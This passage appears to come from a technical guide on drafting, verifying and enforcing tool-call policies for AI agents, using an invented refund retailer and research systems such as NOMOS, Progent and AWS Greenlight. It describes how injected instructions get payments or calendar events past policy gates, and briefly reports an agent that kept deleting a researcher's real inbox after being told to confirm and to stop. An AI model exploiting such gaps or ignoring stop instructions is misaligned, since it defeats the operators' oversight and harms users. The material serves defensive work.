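Progent's 5.6% is 16 successful attacks, 9 of which came from a single request, "pay the bill, like last month". The request doesn't include the recipient's account, so a policy drafted from it can allow a payment but can't restrict where the money goes. When an injected instruction supplies the attacker's account number, the call still fits the policy. Requiring approval for expansions wouldn't help if the first policy already allowed any recipient, because paying the attacker wouldn't require an expansion. Another 3 attacks succeeded when the user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the remaining 4 when the user asked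 it to send a refund but didn't give an account.

The document-based rule allows payments only to recipients that the user named or that appear in the transaction history. It doesn't depend on how the user phrases the request, and it blocked all 37 attempts to pay the attacker in these tasks. However, it also blocks the real bill payment, because the legitimate recipient appears only in the file containing the bill. In 8 of the 288 attacks, the agent sent an injected payment to somebody already in the history. The rule permits these payments, and the benchmark doesn't count them as successes for the attacker.

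The comparison comes from a competitor of Progent and uses one fairly small model, while Progent's own tests used GPT-4o. NOMOS also had some advantage on the tasks without attacks, because Yu and colleagues had already revised their banking policy to interfere less with them. Its completion rate on those tasks was 8.3 percentage points higher than Progent's, but with only 16 tasks the difference isn't statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.2 points in Progent's favour to 25.0 in NOMOS's). The explanation of the failed bill payments is more convincing than the percentages, because it follows from what the request leaves out.

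A policy drafted from a request can avoid this failure if its rules can refer to the source of a value. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark task in which a shopper asks for more of an item she bought last month. The rule requires the product number in the cart to come from the matching row of her order history. A bank could similarly require a payment's recipient to come from last month's payment of the same bill. On AgentDyn, the benchmark of open-ended tasks, an agent governed by such rules completed 61% of its tasks, and no attack succeeded. With Progent, few attacks succeeded in the same test, but the agent also completed few tasks. This group was also testing its own system, and people had checked the generated rules by hand.

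### Which source takes precedence

A policy may now contain rules from three sources that disagree. The organisation's own rules should set the outer limit. Evidence from a task or from recordings may narrow that limit, but it shouldn't widen it without approval. The gate then allows a call only if it belongs to

O ∩ T ∩ L,

where O is the set of calls that the organisation's rules allow, T is the set that the task policy allows, and L is the set that the learned policy allows. A team that drafts from only one of these extra sources leaves the other out. In Cedar, the simplest way to get this result is to let the extra sources add only `forbid` rules, since a prohibition always overrides a permission.

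Zhou and Zhang describe authority in a similar way. A task gives the agent part of the user's authority, within organisational policy, and explicit approval can expand that grant. Information the agent finds during the task can inform its decisions but doesn't give it more authority. For example, the agent may find a colleague's address in a directory, but that doesn't give it permission to send her the payroll.

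Progent follows this order only in part. Shi and colleagues let an organisation write generic rules that apply to every task, and the gate checks the task policy only if no generic rule decides the call. A task policy therefore can't override a generic prohibition, but it also can't narrow a generic permission. If the retailer made its $200 permission a generic rule, an injected instruction could get the agent to refund $150 on the wrong order, even if the task policy covered only the customer's kettle. To prevent this, the gate has to allow a call only if both policies allow it.

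Approval has to come from someone with authority over the limit. An employee can let her assistant read another folder she has access to, because that widens only the task policy. But only the owner of clause 2 can raise the refund limit, even if many refunds in the recordings exceed it.

Narrowing can also do harm. If a learned limit of $185 blocks a $190 refund required by consumer law, the retailer may miss the deadline for paying it. The gate should therefore usually escalate a call that breaks only a learned rule, because the call may be legitimate work that nobody did during staging.

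## Deciding which actions go to a person

Every rule that escalates a call to a person takes up that person's time and keeps a customer waiting, and people who receive too many escalations start approving them without reading. But a policy that escalates too few calls lets harmful ones run without review. The team therefore needs a reason for each escalation rule, which may be a duty in a source document, the harm a wrong call could do, or information the gate lacks.

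### Approval duties and the size of the harm

Some clauses already name an approver. The invented retailer's clause 2 names a supervisor, so the team only has to copy the range and the role into a rule. The team can't drop such a rule just because the approvals have become a nuisance. Only the clause's owner can decide that, and if the duty comes from a law, nobody at the company can.

If no clause names an approver, the team can ask how much harm a wrong decision would do and whether anyone could undo it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that people deciding on an agent's permissions care about the risk, whether they can undo the action, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. For the refund agent, the answers differ by tool. `find_customer` and `get_order` change nothing. Staff can correct a wrong address until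 the parcel leaves the warehouse. Money refunded to the wrong customer may not be recoverable. An e-mail containing someone else's records is worse because no later action can reverse a disclosure, as Zhou and Zhang point out.

A rough test combines these considerations. Asking a person is worth it when

p × q × L > c,

where p is the probability that the call is wrong, q is the probability that the reviewer notices, L is the loss that nobody could recover afterwards, and c is the cost of the review. Few organisations know p with any precision, and some losses have no sensible price. The test is still useful because it includes q, which is easy to forget. If reviewers approve everything, q is zero, and asking them prevents no loss at all.

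### Missing and doubtful facts

ActGov, Zhang and colleagues' system for drafting rules from tasks and attacks, separates hard prohibitions from procedural obligations. Hard prohibitions always block a call, for example when injected text has led to an outbound action. Procedural obligations cover doubtful cases, such as an argument of uncertain origin or a target that only loosely matches the user's request. They require another step before the call may run, and the gate records any approval still outstanding.

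Escalating a doubtful call makes sense if the approver can check facts that the gate can't. For example, a supervisor can look at a photograph to see whether an engraved kettle arrived damaged.

In other cases the gate should block the action. If the customer hasn't authenticated, the agent can fix that itself by calling `find_customer`, so a supervisor isn't needed. The gate should also block if the approver isn't authorized to approve the action. *Janus* (2026), which describes a system that binds each approval to the exact proposal a person was asked about, tested this with loans. A simulated reviewer who approved everything let through 20 loans above the agent's mandate in one set of runs and 21 in another, and a fixed check refused all of them. Blocking is also safer during an outage. If the order system goes down, every refund becomes doubtful at once, and escalating them all would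 overwhelm the supervisors.

Asking a person to review a model's low-confidence labels catches only some of its errors. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a gate for people who don't write software. A language model reads each tool's description and labels the tool's consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. The user then sets one rule per consequence: allow, ask or never. If several rules match, the strictest applies. If no rule matches or the model reports low confidence, the gate asks the user. In a simulation that set each consequence to "never" in turn, the gate failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped. Asking the user about low-confidence labels reduced that to 11%, but raised the share of harmless tools that the gate interrupted from 4% to 7%. The model had mislabeled most of the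 missed tools with high confidence.

### What an escalation contains

Suppose the agent proposes a $640 refund for an espresso machine. The gate holds the call and sends the supervisor this request:

```json
{
  "call": {
    "tool": "issue_refund",
    "order_id": "E-20417",
    "amount": 64000
  },
  "clause": "Refunds above $200 and up to $1,000 need a supervisor",
  "facts": {
    "customer_authenticated": true,
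    "order_price": 64000,
    "already_refunded": 0
  },
  "approver_role": "support supervisor",
  "answer_within_minutes": 30,
  "if_no_answer": "block and pass the case to the refunds team"
}
```

The approval request shows the call itself, not the agent's account of it. In the loan tests, *Janus* also paid four loans in one set of runs and three in the other because the model's declaration understated the request. A supervisor who relies on the model's summary can make the same mistake. The facts should come from the order system, and the approval request should show their source. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing reviewers where data came from and whether it is trusted, since attackers may try to manipulate what the prompt displays.

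Without the clause, the supervisor may check whether the customer is genuine, which the gate has already done, instead of whether $640 is a reasonable amount. Restricting the decision to her role prevents anyone who benefits from it, including the customer in the chat, from making it.

The time limit is there because facts can change. For example, another colleague may refund the order within the hour. If nobody answers in time, the gate should block the call, since a missing answer isn't approval. But the retailer may still owe the customer money, so an unanswered request has to go to somebody who can pay the customer within any legal deadline.

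### One approval for one call

The supervisor's approval covers one refund of $640 on order E-20417. Under the rule that Yu and colleagues apply to confirmations in NOMOS, even a failed attempt uses up the approval, so a retry needs a new one. A timeout could mean that the payment server was merely busy, or that it paid the $640 and its reply got lost. In the second case, a retry would pay the customer twice. Asking again gives the supervisor a chance to check the payment record first.

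The payment server can ignore repeated requests if the gate attaches the same identifier to every attempt at a refund. Zhou and Zhang explain that this isn't enough for an agent because, unlike an ordinary program, it may not retry the same request. After a timeout, it may change the amount, split the payment or switch to another tool, and the new call no longer carries the old identifier. Until somebody has established what happened, the retailer should count the $640 as spent when it checks further refunds on that order.

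Strict consumption of confirmations can make a rule refuse too many calls. Yu and colleagues checked their rules against recorded conversations. In runs that had ended well, one rule would have refused five of the six calls to a rarely used tool, mainly because earlier writes had used up the confirmations.

A supervisor who notices a mistake after approving a call should be able to withdraw her approval before the call runs. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 research papers and open-source systems and found that few let users edit or revoke permissions they had granted. Once the payment server has the request, withdrawing approval doesn't cancel the payment. A policy change can also make a pending approval out of date.

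### Counting the approvals

Suppose the invented agent makes 10,000 refund calls a day, and 6% of them are for more than $200 but none are for more than $1,000. Under Clause 2, 600 calls then go to supervisors each day. At two minutes per call, that takes 20 staff hours a day.

If the owner of clause 2 raises the threshold to $400 and 2% of the calls exceed it, the supervisors get 200 requests a day, which take 6 hours and 40 minutes to review. The retailer saves 13 hours and 20 minutes a day, but 400 refunds of between $200 and $400 go out each day without anyone reviewing them.

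If those refunds average $300, they add up to $120,000 a day. With 1% of them wrong, the retailer pays out about $1,200 a day by mistake. Having supervisors check them would have cost $400 a day, at $30 an hour. By the test above, the old threshold was worth keeping only if the supervisors would have caught at least a third of the wrong refunds.

The average also hides some of the risk. If the agent misreads a new price list, it could make the same mistake in hundreds of refunds before anyone notices, and customers who want to cheat will learn to ask for $390. The retailer can limit both problems by having supervisors check a random 5% of the unreviewed refunds after payment, which is 20 cases and 40 minutes a day, and by setting a daily cap on the total. The cap would make the gate escalate again when refunds rise suddenly.

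### How well people review

The best-known figures on approvals come from the coding assistant Claude Code, which by default asked developers before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Developers approved 93% of prompts according to an earlier Anthropic figure reported in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the commands, which removes most of the prompts.

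Anthropic itself says that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. A careful reviewer would approve those too, so neither percentage shows that anyone approved carelessly. A test with commands known to be dangerous is more informative. According to the software vendor Hyrax, Anthropic's testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937 of them. The testers' catch rate fell from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

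Anthropic makes the classifier and benefits from the comparison, and this account of the test is second-hand. If the figures are right, tiredness explains only part of the problem, because even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and infers that developers read plans carefully but click through individual prompts. That seems plausible, but people may reject plans more often just because a plan contains more to disagree with.

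Yan had 113 US participants from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of e-mail, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group reviewed every action. For another, a model allowed 8 actions and referred the other 10, including all 7 excessive ones, to the participants. The third group first set allow, ask or never rules for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

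| Group | Prompts per person | Excessive actions blocked | Excessive actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model reviews first | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Sets own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The people who set their own rules got the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant tried to act, and then they usually approved the action. Of the 148 excessive actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 by hand. The group also didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting rules.

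Fatigue can't easily explain this, since the group that saw the most prompts blocked the most. Perhaps people who have asked to be consulted feel that the rule has already protected them, but the study can't show that. The study also involved no real money, and Yan later recruited extra participants for the third group only, so the assignment wasn't fully random. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the group that approved everything remained statistically reliable.

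Supervisors know more about refunds than these participants knew about the assistant's tasks, so the retailer should measure q for itself. It can occasionally add a refund that should clearly be refused to the queue, set the gate to block it even if a supervisor approves it, and count how many the supervisors catch. If they did no better than Anthropic's testers, reviewing refunds between $200 and $400 would pay for itself only if at least about 2.5% of them were wrong.

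### Asking less often

Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to constant requests tended to be review by a model, which users can't always control. Researchers have tried other ways to reduce the number of requests.

One approach is to predict the user's answer. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a user would share a piece of data, and they propose asking the user only if the model is unsure. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a system, different from the loan system of the same name, to compare six designs for a permission assistant in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. User input improved privacy and security considerably, and AI help with the decisions could reduce the effort, but no design was best in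 all cases. One of the assistants turns a single decision into a broader rule, and according to Yan, the simulations showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one. For example, a supervisor who approves $640 for a broken espresso machine has not decided whether to approve spending on the next one.

Prudentia, the agent that Kolluri and colleagues designed, reduces approval requests by planning to avoid them. Software labels all data as trusted or untrusted and keeps untrusted text, such as an incoming e-mail, in variables that the planning model can pass to tools without reading. Once the model opens such a variable, every later consequential call needs approval. Earlier agents of this type had no access to the rules and opened variables needlessly. Prudentia's model receives the labels and each tool's policy, and it must justify opening a variable before doing so.

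It can also ask the user to endorse a text, and the endorsement changes the text's label to trusted. If an e-mail lists ten things to do, endorsing the e-mail once replaces ten approvals.

On the AgentDojo benchmark with o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals in total across the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for its predecessor, FIDES. Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% against 75.7%. With o3-mini, it completed 59.1% of the tasks without any approval, compared with 24.3% for an agent that asked before every consequential call. No people took part. The researchers assumed that a reviewer would approve every legitimate call and stop every attack, which is hard to believe given the Claude Code figures.

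An endorsement also makes more actions depend on a single answer from the user. If the e-mail with ten tasks hides an eleventh, the user who endorses the e-mail also approves the hidden task. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer the same shortcut for releasing private data, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends too much on the situation.

The retailer can get some of the benefit while keeping the rule of one approval per call. If a manufacturer recalls an espresso machine, a supervisor can approve a list of 40 orders with the refund amount for each, and the gate crosses off each refund as it runs. A refund for an order that isn't on the list, or a second refund for one that is, needs a new request.

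### Approving every step, or only those that can't be undone

AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, has argued that having people check each step won't make long agent runs trustworthy. As ITWeb reported, he made the case while presenting AWS Greenlight, the company's service for generating and enforcing agent rules. He said that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 steps leaves a success rate of about 35%. The exact figure is slightly higher:

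(1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.37.

The calculation assumes that a mistake at one step doesn't make a mistake at the next more likely. But agents' errors often have a common cause, such as a misread instruction. If the same number of errors came in bursts of ten, about 90% of runs would contain no errors, and the rest would contain at least ten each.

The figure accounts for the agent's errors but not the reviewer's. Including the reviewer's performance makes it an argument against having a person approve every step. If the reviewer caught 13.6% of the mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the share of error-free runs would rise only from 37% to 42%. At two minutes a step, the review would also take 33 hours per run.

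But the calculation counts all errors equally, even though some are easily corrected, such as fetching the wrong order. If a run of 1,000 steps contains one large payment, a supervisor can spend ten minutes on that payment and ignore the other steps. She may also catch a mistake that no rule describes, such as a refund that is within every limit but goes to a customer who wanted an exchange. Kolluri and colleagues concede that their method's checks guarantee protection against injected instructions, but not against a model that misunderstands the task. Some approvals are needed anyway to satisfy regulators.

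For such actions, the system has to ask a person before the call runs. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. A gate could have held the first deletion until she approved it.

Reserving approvals for such actions also keeps the queues short. With five supervisors on duty, each gets 120 requests a day at the $200 threshold and 40 at the $400 threshold. After 50 prompts, Anthropic's testers were blocking only about one dangerous command in twenty. The $400 threshold keeps each supervisor below that count, though nobody has shown that supervisors tire at the same rate as the testers.

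## Checking generated rules before they take effect

A generated rule can compile and name a real tool, yet still block every refund or allow refunds that its author wanted to stop. A team can find many of these errors before the rule governs live calls, ideally starting with the checks that take the least effort. Software compares each rule with the tools' input schemas, and a solver then searches for calls that the full set of rules would wrongly allow or block. Replay and log-only mode test the rules on real calls. A person then has to decide whether each rule matches the meaning of its source clause.

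### Structural checks

RESOLVE, the checking pass in NOMOS, uses neither a language model nor a solver. Yu and colleagues give it the candidate rule, the tools' schemas and the notes that a person wrote for each predicate. These notes list the arguments the predicate reads and the tools that can clear it, meaning that a successful call to one of them stops the rule from blocking. For each candidate, RESOLVE takes these steps:

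1. Reject the candidate if its condition isn't on the fixed list.
2. Look up the rule type and predicate for that condition.
3. Reject the candidate if only certain tools can clear the predicate and the agent has none of them.
4. Drop any tools the agent doesn't have, and reject a rule for "all tools" that it can't narrow to particular ones.
5. If the rule requires confirmation, keep only tools that change something.
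6. Drop each tool that accepts none of the arguments the predicate reads.
7. Drop each tool that can clear the predicate.
8. Reject the candidate if no tools remain.

It then checks the remaining candidate rules against each other for contradictory requirements on the same tool, such as an order having to be both pending and delivered.

Yu and colleagues counted the structural defects in two customer-service policies:

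| Defect | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would clear it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule requires confirmation for read-only tools | 5 | 0 |
| The predicate reads an argument the tool lacks | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool can clear the predicate | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers all tools and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 7 |

In the airline domain, 29 candidate rules (37%) failed the checks, as did 13% of the candidates in the retail domain. RESOLVE repaired 5 of the 29 airline candidates and rejected the other 24. No candidate in either domain failed because it named a tool that doesn't exist, so a reviewer looking only for invented tool names would have missed every failure. The checks were still needed with a stronger model. When a frontier model extracted the airline rules, six of its 91 candidates read an argument the tool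 doesn't take.

In the customer-service version of NOMOS, a rule that depends on a missing argument would block its tool permanently. The gate in the version for AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, has the opposite problem, because a prohibition with a missing argument never blocks anything. Rules compiled for AgentDojo's Slack tasks without a check for missing arguments let 15 of 105 attacks succeed. After the compiler moved the affected bindings to a broader predicate, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed far fewer legitimate tasks.

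To measure what each check contributes, Yu and colleagues drew a new set of candidates and switched the checks off. With no checks, the compiler produced 14 airline rules and 5 retail rules, of which 8 and 3 respectively could never work. With every check on, it produced no such rules, but this result is less impressive because the test for rules that can never work covers the same defects as three of the checks. The figures for unchecked rules are more useful, since they show what a team would deploy if it trusted the model's output.

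Rejecting a rule can also leave a clause without one. The team should therefore return the clause to its list as unenforced, then either draft a new rule or assign the clause to another control.

### Rules that lock the agent out

The benchmark's retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the only two that could authenticate the user, one by e-mail address and the other by name and zip code. If a customer gives her e-mail address, the rule blocks the agent from looking her up because she isn't authenticated yet, so she can never be authenticated.

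Step 7 fixes this. The invented retailer's clause 1 has the same fault when read literally, and the step repairs it as follows:

- Tools the candidate covers: `find_customer`, `get_order`, `issue_refund`, `update_address`, `send_email`
- Tools that can clear the predicate: `find_customer`
- Tools the repaired rule covers: `get_order`, `issue_refund`, `update_address`, `send_email`

The agent can now authenticate the customer, and it still can't do anything else until it has.

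RESOLVE applies this step to one rule at a time, so it misses deadlocks that take two rules. Suppose the retailer wants to stop the agent from browsing customer records and adds the clause "Open the order before searching for the customer". The policy then contains these two rules:

- Block `find_customer` until `get_order` has returned an order.
- Block `get_order` until `find_customer` has returned a match.

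Both rules pass the check because neither blocks the tool that clears it. But each blocks the tool that clears the other, so neither tool can ever run. The other three tools require authentication, so the agent can do nothing. Yu and colleagues built a two-rule file of this kind from their own predicates, and their gate loaded it without reporting a problem.

A simple check on the whole rule set would find the problem. The software lists every tool that can run at the start of a conversation. It then adds each tool whose preconditions the listed tools or the customer's messages can satisfy, and repeats this until the list stops growing. Any tool not on the list by then can never run. With both of the retailer's rules in place, the list stays empty. Without the new rule, the software adds `find_customer` and then `get_order`. The check assumes that a fact stays true once established, so it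 can miss deadlocks that arise when an approval expires.

### Asking a solver about every possible call

Structural checks compare names, so they miss the many errors that lie in values. A solver can find these errors. Software first translates the policy's rules into a formula that is true of exactly the calls the gate allows. The team then adds a condition describing the calls it wants to check for, and the solver either returns a call that satisfies both the formula and the condition or proves that none exists.

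Take the invented retailer's three Cedar rules for clause 2, and suppose the billing team has since added its permission to refund any disputed order. Let *a* be the amount in cents, *s* whether a supervisor has approved, and *d* whether the order is disputed. The gate allows a refund exactly when

(a ≤ 20000 or (a ≤ 100000 and s) or d) and not (a > 100000).

The team wants to know whether a refund above $200 can run without a supervisor, so it adds

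a > 20000 and not s.

The solver might answer with *a* = 20001, *s* = false, *d* = true, a refund of $200.01 on a disputed order. The existing prohibition covers only refunds above $1,000, so disputed refunds between $200 and $1,000 skip the supervisor. The retailer can close the gap with another rule:

```cedar
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when { context.input.amount > 20000 }
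unless {
  context.facts has supervisor_approved &&
  context.facts.supervisor_approved
};
```

If the team repeats the query, the solver reports that no such call exists. This result is a proof about the formula, and it covers every amount, including those nobody would have thought to test.

The same method finds conditions that can never hold, such as `amount > 20000 && amount <= 10000`, where somebody dropped a zero from the $1,000 limit. It also finds permissions that a prohibition cancels completely. For example, the sales team might permit refunds above $1,000 for its best customers when another department prohibits all refunds above that amount. Cedar doesn't treat this as a conflict, because the prohibition overrides the permission. But the new permission has no effect, and the two departments evidently disagree about the limit.

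A rule that looks finished can still have gaps that are hard to see. AWS's example rule for refunds below $500, which Brooker (2026) also gives, sets no minimum, so it permits negative amounts. A solver asked for a permitted amount outside the range from 0 to 500 would return a negative number. The retailer's $200 permission has the same gap. A refund of minus $50 might fail or charge the customer, depending on the payment server, so the retailer should set a minimum in the rule or the input schema.

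AWS argues that this kind of enforcement can only scale if the policies are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour, and says it designed Cedar for this purpose. However, the analysis only answers the questions someone thinks to ask, so it misses any clause that nobody turned into a rule or a question. The solver also doesn't check the facts it is given, so its proof would hold even if the rule used cents and the refund tool used dollars. Without further information, a solver may also return impossible cases, such as an order whose refunds exceed what the customer paid. The team can rule these out by adding an assumption, but a false assumption can hide a real gap.

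### Solvers and proofs in research systems

Yu and colleagues describe a system by Mondl and colleagues in which a model generates Cedar policies from the agent's instructions and a fixed program runs Cedar's analyser on them. The analyser checks for problems such as conflicts and policies that have no effect, and the results guide the next draft. Mondl and colleagues also replay recorded runs from MedAgentBench, a benchmark of medical tasks, to measure how much of the original specification the policies cover. This measurement is useful because policies can be consistent and still omit much of the specification.

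In VeriGuard, the contract that the model-written code must satisfy is a Hoare triple,

{P} C {Q},

which means that if P is true before code C runs, Q is true afterwards. For the refund tool, a contract might be:

{`amount` is a whole number} `guard(amount, approved)` {if the result is "allow", then `amount` ≤ 20000 or `approved` is true}

Nagini, a Python verifier, tries to prove this. If the proof fails, the model uses the counterexample to revise the code, repeating until the proof succeeds. The proof covers every input, whereas the tests that Zwerdling and colleagues use for their guard code cover only the examples they contain. But somebody has to write a contract for each policy, and contracts can contain mistakes too. The contract above omits the $1,000 ceiling, so VeriGuard could verify a guard that lets a supervisor approve $5,000.

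Winston and colleagues translate policies into SMT-LIB, a standard input language for solvers, with a model's help and a person's guidance. Their solver runs on every call, but a team with rules in this form could presumably also use the solver to answer general questions about the rules before deployment.

It isn't clear how many more errors these methods catch than the structural checks do. Yu and colleagues know of no other system that reports how often each kind of defect occurs. They found every structural defect in their two compilations without a solver, but each NOMOS rule contains only one named predicate, which leaves little for a solver to analyse. Cedar rules can combine several thresholds and conditions, as in the disputed refund case, so a team that writes such rules has more reason to use a solver.

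### AWS Greenlight

In December 2026, AWS introduced a preview of Greenlight, a service that drafts, analyzes and enforces policies. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, a language model drafts the policies from material that a team selects. This can include business data, procedures, security standards, runbooks, logs of tool calls, and graphs from AWS Context, which maps how a company's information is connected. Greenlight denies access to tools and network destinations by default, and the team decides which connections to allow.

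Greenlight uses automated reasoning to flag conflicting rules and find ways the agent could reach resources outside its approved access. The second check is useful because the gate can't stop calls that don't pass through it. Before accepting a proposed change, a team can see which scenarios and recorded calls the change would block. Approved policies then go to AWS's gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents.

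That preview is most useful for changes that tighten the rules. The billing team's permission for disputed orders would block nothing new, so the list of blocked calls would be empty. To catch a change like that, the team needs a list of newly allowed calls or a solver question like the one above.

AWS executives have described the proof differently. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* reports chief executive Matt Garman's claim that the logic leaves no room for misinterpretation and that an agent can't break a rule once an organisation has specified it. Shawn Bice, the company's vice president of AI services, made a narrower claim, reported in the Czech magazine Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*. He said that Greenlight shows a counterexample if it finds a path that breaks a rule. If it finds none, he considers that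 a mathematical proof, but only for the policies and the system that the organisation has specified and modelled.

Bice's description is the reliable one. A language model drafts the rules before the proof begins, so if the draft gets a clause wrong, Greenlight can prove that the agent follows the wrong rule. Bice also declined to give a general estimate of how long it takes to turn a company's policies into rules. Requirements from legal, finance and other teams may contradict each other. Greenlight can help find the contradictions, but people have to resolve them. The quality of results from AWS's product for checking chatbot answers also depends on how well the customer has defined the policy, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026).

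The launch coverage lists companies that plan to use Greenlight, including Delta Air Lines, but gives no error rates or independent evaluation. It is therefore unknown how often the drafted rules match their source documents.

### Replaying recorded calls

Replay runs the proposed rules over recorded tool calls to see which ones they would have refused. Yu and colleagues use recordings of an agent working without a gate. Their rules are fixed, so the replay gives the same verdict the live gate would give at that point in the recorded history, and it needs no language model. For each binding, which is one rule paired with one tool, they calculate

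refused calls ÷ all calls to the tool,

counting only runs in which the agent completed its task. They flag the binding if the result is at least 0.9.

This method caught the reversed telecom rule, which had passed every structural check. The rule blocks a call *while* a bill is overdue, although its clause requires an overdue bill before the agent sends a payment request. The compiler had bound it to two tools:

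| Tool | Calls in successful runs | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| `send_payment_request` | 49 | 47 |
| `resume_line` | 44 | 0 |

The first binding blocks payment requests when a bill is overdue, which is the only legitimate reason to send one. Just over half of the agent's successful runs included a payment request. The same rule makes sense on `resume_line`, where it stops the agent from restoring service to a customer who still owes money.

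The team should therefore repair only the binding, not the whole rule. Deleting the rule would let the agent reconnect customers with unpaid bills. Reversing the condition for both tools would be worse, because the gate would block reconnection for customers who had paid. NOMOS can remove the faulty binding automatically, but that leaves the original clause unenforced, so the team still has to add a rule that blocks `send_payment_request` until a bill is overdue.

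The threshold matters because recordings are untidy. If Yu and colleagues had flagged only bindings that refused every call, they would have missed the error, because two payment requests got through. A count of zero refusals should also be read with some caution, because 0 in 44 is still compatible with a true refusal rate of almost 7% if the 44 calls are a fair sample of independent cases. One binding in the airline domain had no recorded calls in successful runs, and Yu and colleagues rightly report it as unobserved rather than safe.

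A binding can stay below the threshold and still be wrong. None of the airline bindings reached 0.9, but the rule "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" refused legitimate work. All 15 calls it refused in successful runs were attempts to change only the cabin, which another clause in the policy permits even for basic economy. Yu and colleagues confirmed four as false refusals. An independent judge model flagged the other 11 for different reasons, such as how the agent had presented the price. A team should read the refused calls for each binding, because a percentage won't reveal this kind of mistake.

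A successful run can include improper calls. For example, an agent can complete a booking without asking for the required confirmation, and a replay will then count the rule's correct refusal as an error. The recording also continues as if the refused call had run, whereas a live agent would get the refusal and try something else. The number of refusals in a replay therefore doesn't predict the number in production.

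A team can use recordings of ordinary work to find rules that block too much. To find missing rules, it needs recordings that contain violations and an independent way to recognise them. Yu and colleagues compared their compiled rules with a set that people had written by hand. The compiled rules refused 228 of the 234 airline calls that the handwritten rules would have refused, and 153 of the 190 retail calls. Each remaining call points to a clause that may lack a rule or a binding. But this comparison can miss mistakes that both sets share. The handwritten rules also banned every flight update on a basic economy booking, so the compiled rule's false refusals were counted as correct.

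Old recordings may also lack facts that new rules need. Suppose the invented retailer starts recording `damage_confirmed` so that customers can get refunds on damaged personalised goods. Last month's recordings don't have this field, so a replay would refuse every refund for an engraved kettle that arrived broken. The team can fill in the missing fact by hand for a sample of old cases, or wait for new cases to be recorded.

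### Trying the rules on live calls

Log-only mode, which records the gate's decisions on live calls without enforcing them, tests both the rules and the code that supplies their facts. For example, the retailer's gate might recognise a match from `find_customer` when the customer gave an e-mail address but not when she gave a phone number. A replay that uses facts prepared by hand wouldn't reveal this error, but the log would show decisions to refuse refunds to customers the agent had just authenticated.

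If the retailer already enforces a policy, it should keep enforcing it and run the new one alongside in log-only mode. The team can then review the calls that only one of the two policies would allow, whether that is the old one or the new one. If there is no earlier policy, a supervisor could approve the agent's refunds during the trial, because log-only mode doesn't block any calls.

How long the trial should run depends on how often the rarest important case occurs. If customers ask for refunds on damaged personalised items about twice a month, a two-week trial has a nearly 40% chance of including no such request. The team can add test cases in a copy of the system to cover events too rare to wait for, including those that happen only at Christmas or after a product recall.

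### Comparing each rule with its clause

The automated checks leave much of the meaning untested. For the five kinds of translation error, they can find roughly the following:

| Error | Structural checks | Solver | Replay of ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed meaning | No | Only if somebody states the intended result | Yes, if it blocks common calls |
| Lost condition or exception | No | Only if somebody states it | Yes, if a lost exception blocks recorded calls |
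| Wrong tool | If the tool is read-only or lacks the argument | Only if somebody states which calls should pass | Yes, if it blocks common calls |
| Invented condition | If no tool can satisfy it | If it can never hold | Yes, if it blocks common calls |
| Omitted clause | No | Only if somebody states the requirement | No |

A reviewer therefore has to compare each rule with nearby clauses as well as its own. The basic economy rule matches its own sentence perfectly, but the permission to change cabins is in a different sentence, which is how the handwritten rules could contain the same mistake as the compiler's.

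A predicate's name can also mislead a reviewer. In AgentDojo's travel tasks, the policy allowed the agent to create a calendar event only if the user had requested its title and participants. The compiled rule required the predicate `action_requested_by_user`, which sounds right, but its code only checks whether the user asked for some change. When a user asked the agent to send an e-mail, an injected instruction got the agent to add a hotel booking to her calendar, and the gate allowed it. Another compilation of the same policy happened to use a stricter predicate that would have blocked the event. The reviewer should therefore read a plain description of what the code tests, preferably with examples of a call that just passes and one that just fails.

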